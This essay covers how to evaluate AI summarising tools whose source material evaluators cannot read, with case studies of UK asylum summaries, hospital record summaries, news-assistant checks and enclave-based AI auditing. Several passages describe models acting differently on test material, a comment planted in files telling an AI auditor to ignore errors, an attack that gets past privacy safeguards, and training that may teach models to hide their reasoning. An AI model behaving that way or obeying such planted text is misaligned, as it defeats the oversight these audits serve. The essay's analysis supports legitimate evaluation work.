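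Suppose the plan lists 410 complaints about credit-report errors and 230 about identity theft. The verifier would reject a summary that called identity theft the more common complaint or mentioned a concept outside the plan. But if the software had misfiled 200 identity-theft complaints as credit-report errors, the plan would be wrong, and the verifier would approve a summary that repeated the error because it has access only to the plan, not the records. Razeghi says the check establishes that a summary is consistent with the plan, not that it is correct or complete relative to the unreleased records.

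Misfiling could easily matter more than the noise. At the privacy setting in Razeghi's main comparisons, one version of the scheme shifts each total by about one record on average, while misfiling 5% of 2,000 complaints would affect 100. Razeghi tested the scheme on public complaints and reviews, treating part of each collection as protected, and found that the versions that add noise to every total kept most of the weight of the leading concepts. But this test compares totals with and without noise, and both depend on the same filing, so it can't detect misfiling. To test the filing, people would have to read some of the public records and assign the concepts themselves.

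### When the hidden data have a different mix

The weak step in all tests on substitute data is the assumption that results on the readable material also hold for the hidden material. The two kinds of material often differ in obvious ways. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of programming in WildChat was 4 to 7 times the share in their donated chats. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and found many requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Such requests were not prominent on Claude.

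A different mix of work and other messages distorts the results even if the classifier works equally well on both sets. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of work messages and wrongly labels 10% of other messages as work. The table shows how the results change as work messages become rarer.

| True share of work messages | Share labelled as work | Work labels that are right | All labels that are right | Kappa |
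|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 34% | 79% | 90% | 0.77 |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 90% | 0.59 |
| 2% | 11.6% | 16% | 90% | 0.24 |

A classifier might mislabel 10% of work messages and 10% of other messages. In public data where half the messages are about work, these errors cancel out and the estimated share of work messages is exactly right. In hidden data where 10% of the messages are about work, the estimate is nearly double the true share, because there are many more other messages to mislabel as work.

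Real studies show the same effects. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a model labelled WildChat conversations as completed, partly completed or not completed, and two people checked 100 conversations with each label. One agreed with the model on 52% of these and the other on 39%. Weighting the same judgments to match the model's mix of labels across the whole collection raised the estimates to 72% and 81%.

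A tool's labels are least reliable for rare categories. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a model labelled messages from chat logs, and its labels matched the human majority 77.9% of the time in a test sample. Two of the researchers then read every message that the model had flagged for violent thoughts. They found that 82 of the 133 flags were right, so an analyst who couldn't read the messages would have reported 51 too many.

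### Correcting the reported share

If the error rates are known, a standard correction recovers the true share. Let r be the proportion of work messages that the classifier recognises and f the proportion of other messages that it wrongly labels as work. Then

labelled share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

and therefore

true share = (labelled share − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives the true rate, 10%. With more than two categories, the same calculation uses a table of how often the classifier gives each label to messages that truly belong to each category.

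The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of r and f. Suppose f was estimated from 100 hand-labelled messages unrelated to work, of which the classifier mislabelled 10. The 95% interval for f runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. With a labelled share of 18%, the corrected share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, even if r is known exactly. Labelling more messages by hand would narrow that range, but classifying more hidden messages wouldn't, because it doesn't improve the estimate of f.

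Changes over time are more reliable than levels when a classifier makes these errors. With constant error rates, the classifier understates a real change but can't create a false one. If r were 90% and f 10%, the reported fall in the share of ChatGPT messages about work from 47% to 27% would correspond to a true fall from 46% to 21%. The blog post suggests that the growth in non-work use might be a product of classification errors, but errors could produce a false trend only if their rates had changed, for instance because people had begun to write their work requests more casually.

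The correction also assumes that r and f are the same on both sets of data. If the classifier mislabelled 20% of non-work messages in the hidden data instead of 10%, it would label 27% of all messages as work, and the correction would give 21%, still more than double the true share. Clio's lower score on harmful topics and the work classifier's lower score in Nigeria suggest that such differences are common. In the econometric study *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) argue that researchers can deal with a model's measurement errors only by collecting validation data and modelling the errors, and they advise against using the model where that is impossible. The best validation set for hidden data is a sample of that data, which someone with access would have to label.

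Without such a sample, an evaluator can still measure errors separately for different kinds of material. Suppose a summarising tool makes a serious error in 4% of short interviews and 20% of long ones. If 80% of the public interviews are short, the test gives an overall error rate of 7.2%. If only 20% of the confidential interviews are short, their expected error rate is 16.8%. The evaluator can make this adjustment without reading the confidential interviews, because the operator can disclose their lengths. The adjustment can't account for differences that nobody has recorded, such as how often the speakers contradict themselves.

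### Planting known items among real cases

An evaluator can reduce the transfer problem by having the operator put invented cases into the tool's normal workload. Suppose a hospital adds 50 invented consultations to its queue, each mentioning one serious drug allergy, and sends the resulting notes to an outside evaluator. If four notes leave out the allergy, the estimated omission rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%. Because the evaluator knows what each invented consultation contained, they can detect an omission even if every note shares it.

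Planted cases measure how the tool handles the faults and facts that the evaluator thought to plant. They show little about how often such facts occur in real records. Invented cases are also often tidier than real ones, in which a patient might mention an allergy halfway through a story about a holiday.

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested the part of Clio that screens group descriptions for private information. They inserted fictional private details, such as names and addresses, into descriptions that had none, making 630 unsafe examples. They mixed these with 607 safe ones, and the screening model classified 98% correctly. But the test didn't include an attacker. Razeghi cites *CLIOPATRA* (2026), in which Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz showed that an attacker who inserts specially written conversations can get past such safeguards and extract information about another user.

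In a system that reports only totals, a few planted records may have no visible effect on the output. Razeghi added invented records about a known concept to the protected data and varied their number. The concept rarely entered the plan when there were few records and entered it more often as the number grew, though it did not always appear in the summary. A test like this shows how common a problem must be before a reader of the summary would learn of it.

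### Tools that behave differently on test material

A tool may do better on test material than on real cases. Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. An AI tool can produce misleading test results even if its maker did not intend it to. Its model may have been trained on the public texts and summaries of them, or its developers may have adjusted the tool until it did well on a well-known test set.

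Language models can also often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to classify transcripts as one or the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. This makes it more plausible that a model would summarise a test interview more carefully than a real one, though it doesn't show that this happens.

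Newly written cases avoid the problem of training on the test, and planting them in the normal workload removes some of the clues that a test is under way. The operator can also copy the format of real records, including their typing errors and missing fields. A person with access could then ask a separate model to pick out the planted records from a mixture of planted and real ones. If it succeeds, the tool may be able to tell them apart too. An evaluator without access can compare features of the outputs that the operator can disclose, such as their length or how often the tool reports missing information. If notes on planted consultations are consistently longer than notes on real consultations of the same length, the tool may be treating the two differently, and the error rate from the test may not apply to the real notes.

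## Audits of deployed tools against the full record

The most direct way to find a tool's error rate on hidden material is to have someone with access to that material check a sample of real outputs against it. Everyone else sees only the results. To judge the audit, they need to know how the auditors chose the sample and what they counted as an error, and organisations don't always publish either.

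### Who sees the asylum summaries

The Home Office, the United Kingdom's interior ministry, usually interviews people who claim asylum, and an interview transcript can exceed 50 pages. Since April 2026, a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation has summarised these transcripts for the caseworkers who decide the claims. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, identified the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026).

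| Who | Interview transcript | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office specialists | Yes | Yes, for the cases they check |
| Caseworkers | Yes | Yes |
| The claimant | Yes | No |
| The public | No | No |

Asylum claimants are well placed to notice a fact missing from a summary of their own interview. They may correct the interview record, but Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that they can't see the AI summary. The Home Office also doesn't tell them it uses AI, according to a legal opinion quoted by ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organisations. Open Rights Group, which commissioned the opinion, says that denying claimants the chance to correct a wrong summary may breach data protection law.

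### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two decision-making units, which the department chose because they were available. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in May and June 2024 and 45 used it in September and October, with a comparison group of 15 each time. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

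Technical specialists reviewed every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary.

Among users of the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in the information. This is probably six people, since the first phase's survey had 26 responses and all its published percentages fit that number. The 95% interval for six out of 26 is 11% to 42%. In the same survey, 77% felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Only six people answered the second survey, and the Home Office left their answers out.

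The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said the lack of references limited the time they saved, and it also made doubtful statements harder to check.

Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. That may be too strong, because someone who already knows the outline of a case can read a transcript faster without skipping anything. The pilot report doesn't show how much of each transcript caseworkers read, and the times came from their own logs.

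Caseworkers have reasons to hurry. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reported a July 2025 survey of 252 caseworkers by the borders inspectorate, which Tuckett now heads. In the survey, 84% believed senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% believed they prioritised its quality. A caseworker who has the transcript but too little time to read it is only partly an informed evaluator.

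### Why unchanged decision quality is weak evidence

In the pilot, the tool did not appear to make decisions better or worse. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion in both.

The Home Office doesn't give the size of the sample. Suppose reviewers examined 50 decisions from each group and about half passed. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups would then run from 20 percentage points worse to 20 points better. Even if they had reviewed all 429 logged cases, the margin of error would have been about 11 points either way. The review could therefore have found no difference even if there was a substantial one.

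The measure was also noisy. Reviewers recorded their verdicts in Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system. For the 12 months to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62%. The inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. That period came after the pilot, but a measure that can differ by eight points for the same decisions is a poor basis for detecting a small effect of the tool.

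In the pilot, specialists also removed the worst summaries before caseworkers could see them. The finding therefore applies to the tool combined with a complete check of its output, and the Home Office dropped that check when it introduced the tool everywhere.

The reviewers attributed no failed decisions to the tool. But a reviewer who notices that a decision ignored an important fact can't tell from the decision alone whether the caseworker overlooked the fact or the summary omitted it. Caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, though people in the experiment with AI summaries of user reviews underestimated how much those summaries had swayed them.

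### Checks after the rollout

The tool went into use on 27 April 2026. Home Office specialists then checked 203 summaries between April and July. The department released the results in response to a freedom of information request, and Illingworth and Open Rights Group used them.

| First review | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 139 | 68% |
| Failed | 45 | 22% |
| Neither | 19 | 9% |

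The published accounts don't directly explain the 19. According to Illingworth, a summary goes to a second review if it fails or if someone flags it, so the 19 may be summaries that specialists flagged but did not fail. In that case, 64 summaries would have gone to second review. The Home Office reported results for 56, so eight may still have been waiting.

Of those 56, 30 failed again and 26 did not, although at least some of the 26 had probably failed the first time. Even specialists with the transcript can disagree about whether a summary is good enough. Counting only the 30 as failures gives a rate of 15% of the sample, or up to 19% if eight more were waiting and all of them failed.

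Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group's conclusion that both rates, 22% and 15%, are significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. However, the rule for failing a summary changed after the pilot. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. The rule they used after the rollout can fail a summary for not being useful but is more lenient about missing information. The rise might reflect worse summaries, harder cases or the change of rule.

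### What a sample of 203 can show

For 45 failures among 203 summaries, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 17% to 28%. This range accounts only for random sampling error. The calculation assumes that the specialists drew the summaries at random from everything the tool produced, that one result didn't affect another, and that the verdicts were right.

The Home Office has not published how it chose the 203 summaries. If specialists looked first at summaries that caseworkers had complained about, the true failure rate could be well below 17%. If they mostly chose summaries of short, simple interviews, it could be above 28%. A larger sample chosen in the same way would narrow the interval but would not correct any such bias.

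Open Rights Group emphasises that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. This figure depends on an estimate, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. Illingworth multiplied an average of 17,515 cases a month by four to get about 70,000. But the tool started at the end of April, so the period was closer to three months. That would give about 55,000 cases and a share just under 0.4%. Some of those cases may not have had a summary, which would raise the share further.

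Checking only a small share of the summaries has little effect on the estimate of the error rate, because a random sample of 203 gives almost the same interval whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. The small share matters much more to the people concerned, because specialists checked almost none of the summaries that caseworkers used.

A sample of this size also provides little information about rare errors or small groups. If one summary in 500 had a catastrophic mistake, a random sample of 203 would include none of them about two times in three. If the sample included ten interviews in a particular language and all ten summaries passed, the true failure rate for that language could still be as high as 28%.

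A larger sample would take longer to check. The table assumes that 22% of summaries fail and that each check takes 72 minutes, the time estimated from the pilot for reviewing a transcript without the tool.

| Summaries checked | 95% interval | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% to 35% | 60 hours |
| 203 | 17% to 28% | 244 hours |
| 740 | 19% to 25% | 888 hours |
| 2,000 | 20% to 24% | 2,400 hours |

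On these assumptions, one check takes as long as the tool saves on about three cases. Checking every summary, as in the pilot, would take far more time than the tool saves, but checking a random sample of 740 would take only as long as the tool saves on about 2,300 cases.

### How the pass rule treats omissions

Specialists score each summary on five criteria. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's rule that a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency with the facts. A summary cannot fail for a low score on relevance, the criterion that covers whether it left out the most important facts from the interview.

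Suppose a claimant describes two arrests, one for breaking a curfew and one for organising a protest, and the summary mentions only the first. Everything in the summary agrees with the transcript, so it scores well for consistency. Its relevance score should be low, because the protest may be the basis of the claim, but the summary can still pass. A specialist could fail it by judging it not useful, but the rule doesn't require this.

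The 22% may therefore understate how many summaries omit an important fact, the fault a reader without the transcript is least likely to notice. The Home Office could help settle the question by publishing the relevance scores of the 139 summaries that passed.

Caseworkers can send complaints about summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven in four months. Illingworth says voluntary reporting always misses cases, so the count shows how caseworkers use the inbox rather than how often summaries fail. If anything close to 22% of summaries were failing, caseworkers reported very few of the bad ones. They may have corrected the rest without reporting them, or never noticed the problems, and no published figure distinguishes the two.

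The Home Office could measure the harm these errors do after a caseworker has had the chance to catch them. It holds the transcripts, summaries and decisions, so specialists could check how often the errors in the 45 failed summaries also appeared in the final decisions.

### The Home Office's position and outside inspection

The Home Office's main defence is that the tool doesn't decide claims. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in a written answer titled *Asylum* that the summaries are an aid and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. Norris added that routine quality checks ask whether caseworkers considered every document supporting a claim. These checks can show that a caseworker consulted the transcript, but not that the summary represented it correctly.

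A week before the rollout, Norris answered a question about error rates with the pilot's figures and said that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had agreed the method. When asked about telling claimants, Norris said that the department doesn't give them details of its processes or tools, and that adding AI had not changed this.

Outsiders have had little success getting more information. In April, another minister would not confirm whether the department would publish its data protection assessments (Tapp, 2026, *Asylum*), and Open Rights Group reports that the department has disclosed them only in redacted form. In June, the information regulator ruled that the department could withhold requested material about the evaluation of the pilots, because it concerned the making of government policy and included information that others had provided in confidence (ICO, 2026, *Secretary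 of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*).

No independent body has inspected the summaries. Tuckett's inspection covered June to December 2025, before the rollout, and only six of the 252 caseworkers surveyed had used the summarising tool. The inspectors found that staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. An audit of the approved tool would miss those uses. *Current inspections* (2026), published by the inspectorate, ICIBI, lists two live inspections as of 27 August, neither about the AI tools. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to request an inspection of the tools and to suspend both in the meantime. The department has no plans for an independent audit, and Illingworth quotes its reason, that the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration".

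The second tool, Asylum Policy Search, would be easier for outsiders to audit. It finds and summarises official notes about conditions in claimants' countries, and the Home Office publishes many of these notes. It also logs every question caseworkers ask, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. If the department released a sample of questions and answers with personal details removed, anyone could compare the answers with the published notes. Home Office specialists were still testing the tool in April, but a minister confirmed in August that the testing had ended, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

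### An audit inside hospital records

Hospitals hold the records, so they can audit their own tools on a larger scale. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues. They studied a summarising tool built into record software from Epic, a large American supplier, at a group of seven hospitals. The tool had written 706 summaries covering 445 patient encounters.

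Doctors could not check every statement in that many summaries, so the researchers built an AI detector to do most of the work:

1. Split each summary into small factual statements.
2. Develop the detector on 30 summaries, which contained 2,012 statements.
3. Compare its verdicts with doctors' verdicts on five more summaries, which contained 295 statements.
4. Run it on the remaining 671 summaries, which contained 40,452 statements.

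The detector flagged 11.79% of the statements in the last group, or about seven per summary. It had agreed with the doctors on 286 of the 295 test statements (96.95%).

The evidence is less exact than Yesil Science's conclusion that the tool fabricated nearly one in eight clinical facts. The summary of the study doesn't show whether the nine disagreements between the detector and doctors were false alarms or missed errors. Assuming the same rate of disagreement on the other summaries, the true share of faulty statements would be about 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms and about 15% if all were missed errors.

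Even that range comes from only five summaries. Statements in one summary often concern the same patient and the same notes, so 295 of them provide less information than 295 from different patients. A detector could do well on five straightforward patients and badly on a sixth with a complicated history. Having doctors check ten statements from each of 30 more summaries would probably reduce the uncertainty more than running the detector on another 40,000 statements.

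The tool used an average of 5.8% of the notes available for each patient, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. That percentage doesn't show how many important facts the summaries omitted, because long hospital records repeat information and a few recent notes may contain most of what a doctor needs. The rate of unsupported statements doesn't show this either, because it doesn't count omissions.

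A figure like the 5.8% can also depend on what the auditor compares each summary with. A summary can accurately represent the notes the tool read and still mislead because a later note, which the tool never read, changed the diagnosis. An auditor would find this error by checking the summary against the whole record, but not by checking it against only the notes the tool read. To tell whether the tool selected notes badly or summarised them badly, the auditor needs a log of which notes the tool used.

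The researchers also regenerated summaries and compared 385 pairs. The two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of the pairs. A statistical check could detect that instability without the record, but it could not measure how much came from errors.

In a survey of clinicians at the hospitals, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification.

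### Journalists checking answers about news

News organisations can check AI answers about their own reporting, because they have the original articles and know the subject. In February 2025 the BBC published a study in which its journalists reviewed four assistants' answers to 100 questions about the news. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article.

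The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, then ran a larger round. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

| Finding | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Serious problem with sources | 31% |
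| Major problem with accuracy | 20% |
| At least one significant problem, Gemini only | 76% |

The first figure counts even accurate answers if they gave no source or attributed a claim to the wrong one, so it is not a rate of false answers. Sourcing was the main reason for Gemini's poor result. Sourcing failures also matter to an evaluator interested in faithfulness, because a wrong citation sends a reader to an article that doesn't contain the claim.

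If the 3,000 answers had been chosen at random, the margin of error on the 45% would be less than two percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because the broadcasters chose the questions and put many of the same ones to every assistant. If all four assistants answered one awkward question badly, it would count as four bad answers. The journalists also worked for organisations whose material the assistants were using, which gave them both expertise and a stake in the outcome.

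Even these evaluators had only part of the context. They could open the pages an answer cited, but not necessarily the others the assistant had retrieved. A claim with no support on the cited page might have come from another page the assistant retrieved or from the model's training. Web pages also change, so someone who repeats the check a year later may read a different article. The results describe the assistants available in 2025, and newer ones may do much better or worse.

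### Context that nobody kept

In the asylum case, an inspector with permission could repeat the checks because the transcripts still exist. But some medical note-taking tools delete the recording of the consultation soon after writing the note. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, whose tool was based on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, erased the audio for "data safety reasons". Clinicians had used the tool in an estimated seven million visits.

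*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) measured Whisper's errors by comparing its transcripts with recordings of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. The 1% can't be applied to Nabla's notes, because Nabla adapted the software and its users recorded different conversations. The study does show that such errors occur, but nobody can count them in consultations whose audio is gone.

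If the transcript survives, an auditor can compare the note with it, but the transcript is also an AI output. Suppose the speech recogniser adds a sentence about chest pain that the patient never said, and the note-writing model repeats it. The note matches the transcript, so the auditor won't find the error by comparing them. The remaining evidence is what the doctor and patient remember, and reading the note may already have influenced the doctor's memory.

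Deleting recordings protects patients, so keeping them all isn't clearly an improvement. A hospital could choose 200 consultations at random each month, with the patients' consent, and have a clinician compare the notes with the audio before the software deletes it. This would give an error rate for that month. Unless the hospital kept those 200 recordings, nobody could later extend the audit to an unusual group of patients or check the clinician's verdicts.

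Axon's Draft One doesn't save its drafts of police reports. An auditor can count the errors in an officer's final report by comparing it with the body-camera footage, but can't determine whether the AI introduced a particular error or the officer added it while editing. Without the draft, the auditor also can't calculate the tool's own error rate or the share of its errors that officers correct.

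In an early scholarly evaluation of the tool, Ian Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, and found that AI assistance did not make officers write reports faster. That result doesn't depend on whether drafts are kept, and it doesn't show how accurate the drafts were.

California has since addressed the gap with Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026. A police agency that uses AI to write a report must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also record who used the AI and which footage the tool worked from. An auditor with access to the first draft, the official report and the footage can separate the tool's errors from the officer's, but only for reports written since the law took effect.

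## Inspection by someone or something allowed to see the context

Outsiders depend on whatever results the Home Office releases to know how well the asylum tool works. In another arrangement, the evaluator still can't read the context but can put their own questions about it to a go-between with access. In the second-floor case, asking whether the passages contained any prices would have been enough.

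The inspector who sees the context for the evaluator can be a person or an AI model. Either way, the evaluator has to decide how far to trust the inspector's answer, since they can't check it against the context themselves.

### Models as trusted third parties

People can already use cryptography to answer some questions about secret data. For example, two people can learn which of them is richer without either revealing how much they have. But the question has to be a precise calculation, unlike "does this note leave out anything important?"

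Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, proposed putting such questions to a language model that both sides trust. The two sides agree beforehand on the model, the exact prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code and database, can output only "YES" or "NO", and must retain nothing afterwards.

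Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this gives weaker guarantees than cryptography, because nobody can prove that a model will answer a loosely worded question correctly. In an early test, they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether colourings of small networks obeyed a simple rule. It was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the correct colourings, though 83% of those it approved were correct. That model is now very old, and ordinary code would do this job perfectly.

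In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, the security expert Bruce Schneier compared such a model with a human go-between. A person remembers the secrets they have read, but the two sides can delete a model when it has finished. They can also test it as often as they like before relying on it. In March 2025 Schneier still considered the idea "mostly science fiction".

### How Agentic Witnessing works

About a year later, Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, described a working prototype. The design relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is hardware that keeps data sealed from the computer's operator and issues a signed statement of which program it loaded. An AI auditor runs inside the enclave, between the owner of some private files and an evaluator who may not read them. An audit has six steps:

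1. The owner sets and signs the limits of the session, for example 40 questions and 50 requests to the owner's files for each question.
2. The auditor starts in the enclave. Both sides compare the hardware's signed statement with the auditor's published code.
3. The owner computes a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and sends the auditor a signed list of them.
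4. The evaluator asks a question. The auditor lists, searches and reads files until it can answer, and stops the audit if a file doesn't match its hash.
5. The auditor answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", without an explanation.
6. The owner and the auditor both sign the answer, together with a fingerprint of everything that passed between them. The auditor encrypts the full log, including its reasons, so that only the owner can open it.

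The fingerprint in the last step is a chain of hashes. It starts from the file list and the session limits, and every exchange updates it:

new hash = hash of (previous hash, request, reply)

Anyone who later altered a file, a request or a reply would get a different final hash.

The short answers limit what the evaluator can learn. A choice among four answers carries at most 2 bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, too few to extract a 256-bit encryption key or copy the files in one session. But the number of bits is a poor measure of harm when a single fact is sensitive, because one answer to "does the record mention HIV?" reveals a diagnosis. Rowstron suggests that the owner could approve each question first, but the owner could then also refuse a question that would expose a fault.

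### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron tested the prototype on the code behind 21 published computing papers, treating the code as private. The evaluator was also an AI agent. It started with five broad questions, broke them into narrow ones for the auditor and wrote a verdict from the answers. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 narrow questions.

Two of the broad questions asked whether the code implemented what the paper described, and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from the code. Of the 42 verdicts, 37 were "yes". Rowstron looked into the other five and found them justified. When the evaluator received a different project's paper, all 42 verdicts were "no".

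A mismatch is easy to detect when the paper is someone else's. Rowstron also reports a harder case, in which the system audited its own code against an early draft of the paper about it. The draft described limits on the number of questions, and the system found that the code did not yet have them.

The remaining three questions concerned only the code, so the wrong paper should have made no difference to them. Even so, 18 of the 63 verdicts (29%) changed between the two runs. (Rowstron reports less than 20% by counting all 105 verdicts.) The least stable question was whether the code implemented its cryptography correctly. Its verdict changed for eight of the 21 projects, switching between "yes" and "no" in five of them. An evaluator who had bought a single audit would have received one of these verdicts with a valid signature and no indication that a second audit might contradict it.

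As a rough baseline with full information, Rowstron gave a coding tool, Gemini CLI, the papers and unrestricted access to the code. Gemini CLI disputed 11 of the 105 verdicts, but in three of those it disputed only the reasons. In one of the three, it agreed that the project was complete and tested but found that the evaluator had named the wrong main programming language. An evaluator that receives only one-word answers can easily give a wrong reason for a correct verdict.

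This agreement probably overstates the system's accuracy. The coding tool could see the verdicts it was checking, and it used the same Gemini model as the auditor, so the two may share errors. No person checked every verdict. The projects were also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training, which wouldn't be true of a confidential case file. Rowstron expects the method to work on documents and other data but tested it only on code.

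### What the signature proves

For StreamBox, one of the 21 projects, the system correctly concluded that the code did not implement the paper's design. In reply to another question, it concluded that the code was complete and tested, although the coding tool found that the source files were empty skeletons. The signatures would have been equally valid for the wrong conclusion and the correct one.

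| What the evaluator wants to know | Does the signed record show it? |
|---|---|
| Which version of each file the auditor read | Yes |
| Whether the owner changed a file during the audit | Yes |
| Which auditing program ran | Yes, if the enclave is genuine and the program's code is public |
| What steps the program took | Yes, but only the owner can open the full log |
| Which outside model the program consulted | No |
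| Whether the owner supplied every relevant file | No |
| Whether the verdict is right | No |

Another project, Sarathi-Serve, shows why an auditor needs all the relevant files. The auditor found no good evidence that the paper's results came from the code, because the experiment scripts were missing. But the paper had directed readers to a separate version of the code for reproducing the results, and the auditor had apparently received a different one, so the verdict was misleading about the project even though it was reasonable for the files supplied. The missing files made this project look worse, but an owner could also make a project look better by withholding damaging files.

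A record made when the tool reads its context could reduce this problem. For example, if a hospital's software stored a hash of each note as a summarising tool read it, an auditor could later confirm that they had received the same notes. The auditor would still need other evidence that those notes were the patient's whole record.

The owner can also plant instructions in the files, such as a comment telling any AI reader to ignore errors. The auditor has to read the files to do its job, so Rowstron doesn't try to keep such text out. The design guarantees that any planted text the auditor reads is kept in a signed log, which could serve as evidence in court. This deters an owner who expects someone to open the log. An evaluator who receives a clean verdict has little reason to demand that it be opened, and can't read it without the owner's help.

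The test didn't examine the seal, because Rowstron simulated the enclave on a computer without the necessary hardware. The auditor also sent material from the files to a Gemini model on Google's servers. In that arrangement, the model's supplier sees part of the private data, and the enclave provides no proof of what happens on the supplier's machines. *VET Your Agent* (2025), a study of how to verify AI agents, concludes that no existing type of proof is sufficient for agents that call a remote model, but notes that recent chips can run large models inside an enclave. Running the model there would remove that weakness, but the owner would still control which files it sees.

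A valid proof of a model's accuracy can still be misleading. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied schemes in which a company proves that its model reaches a certain accuracy on a test set without revealing the model. If the company knows the test set in advance, it can construct training data that make the model do well on those items and badly on others. One model certified as more than 99% accurate scored below 30% on fresh items of the same kind. Of nine published schemes, three were vulnerable to this attack, and three more would be if the auditor used public test data, as their descriptions suggest.

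The cryptography in these schemes worked as designed, but the proofs were about a fixed test set, and the people relying on them wanted to know about future use. To address this, Luck and colleagues propose testing on data independent of both the model and its training data, which in practice means a continuing supply of fresh items.

By this standard, Agentic Witnessing is partly sound. The owner has to commit to a set of files before the evaluator asks anything, so it can't tailor them to a particular question. But an owner who can guess the subject of the audit can prepare the files beforehand, and the protocol doesn't ensure that the audited files are the ones a deployed tool reads. A hospital could pass an audit on complete records while its note-writing tool worked from only part of them.

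### Human reviewers inside a company

A human reviewer can ask for an explanation, notice an evasive answer and request another document. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has described in unusual detail what Anthropic let it see. In 2025 Anthropic showed METR the full text of a report on the risk that its Claude models might carry out sabotage, as well as the redacted version it planned to publish. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers also saw an unredacted draft of an internal review, sample data from earlier tests and written answers to a checklist of assumptions. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

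Anthropic asked the reviewers to comment publicly on the redactions. They considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of their disagreements with the report. They found the redactions small, justified on balance and clearly marked. Only the redactions about differences in capability between models mattered to their assessment, and at their suggestion Anthropic described in the public version what it had shared with them about those differences. Readers can normally only guess whether a redacted passage matters, so the reviewers' comments are useful even though they reveal none of the missing text.

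Reading the documents was not enough to find every error. Anthropic first indicated in its checklist answers that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only compared the report with the checklist answers would have repeated the mistake.

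METR did not have access to all of the context. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model. It had also arranged to question employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers, to see whether theirs would match, but had interviewed only one before publishing. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. The reviewers understood the purpose as preventing leaks, not approving conclusions.

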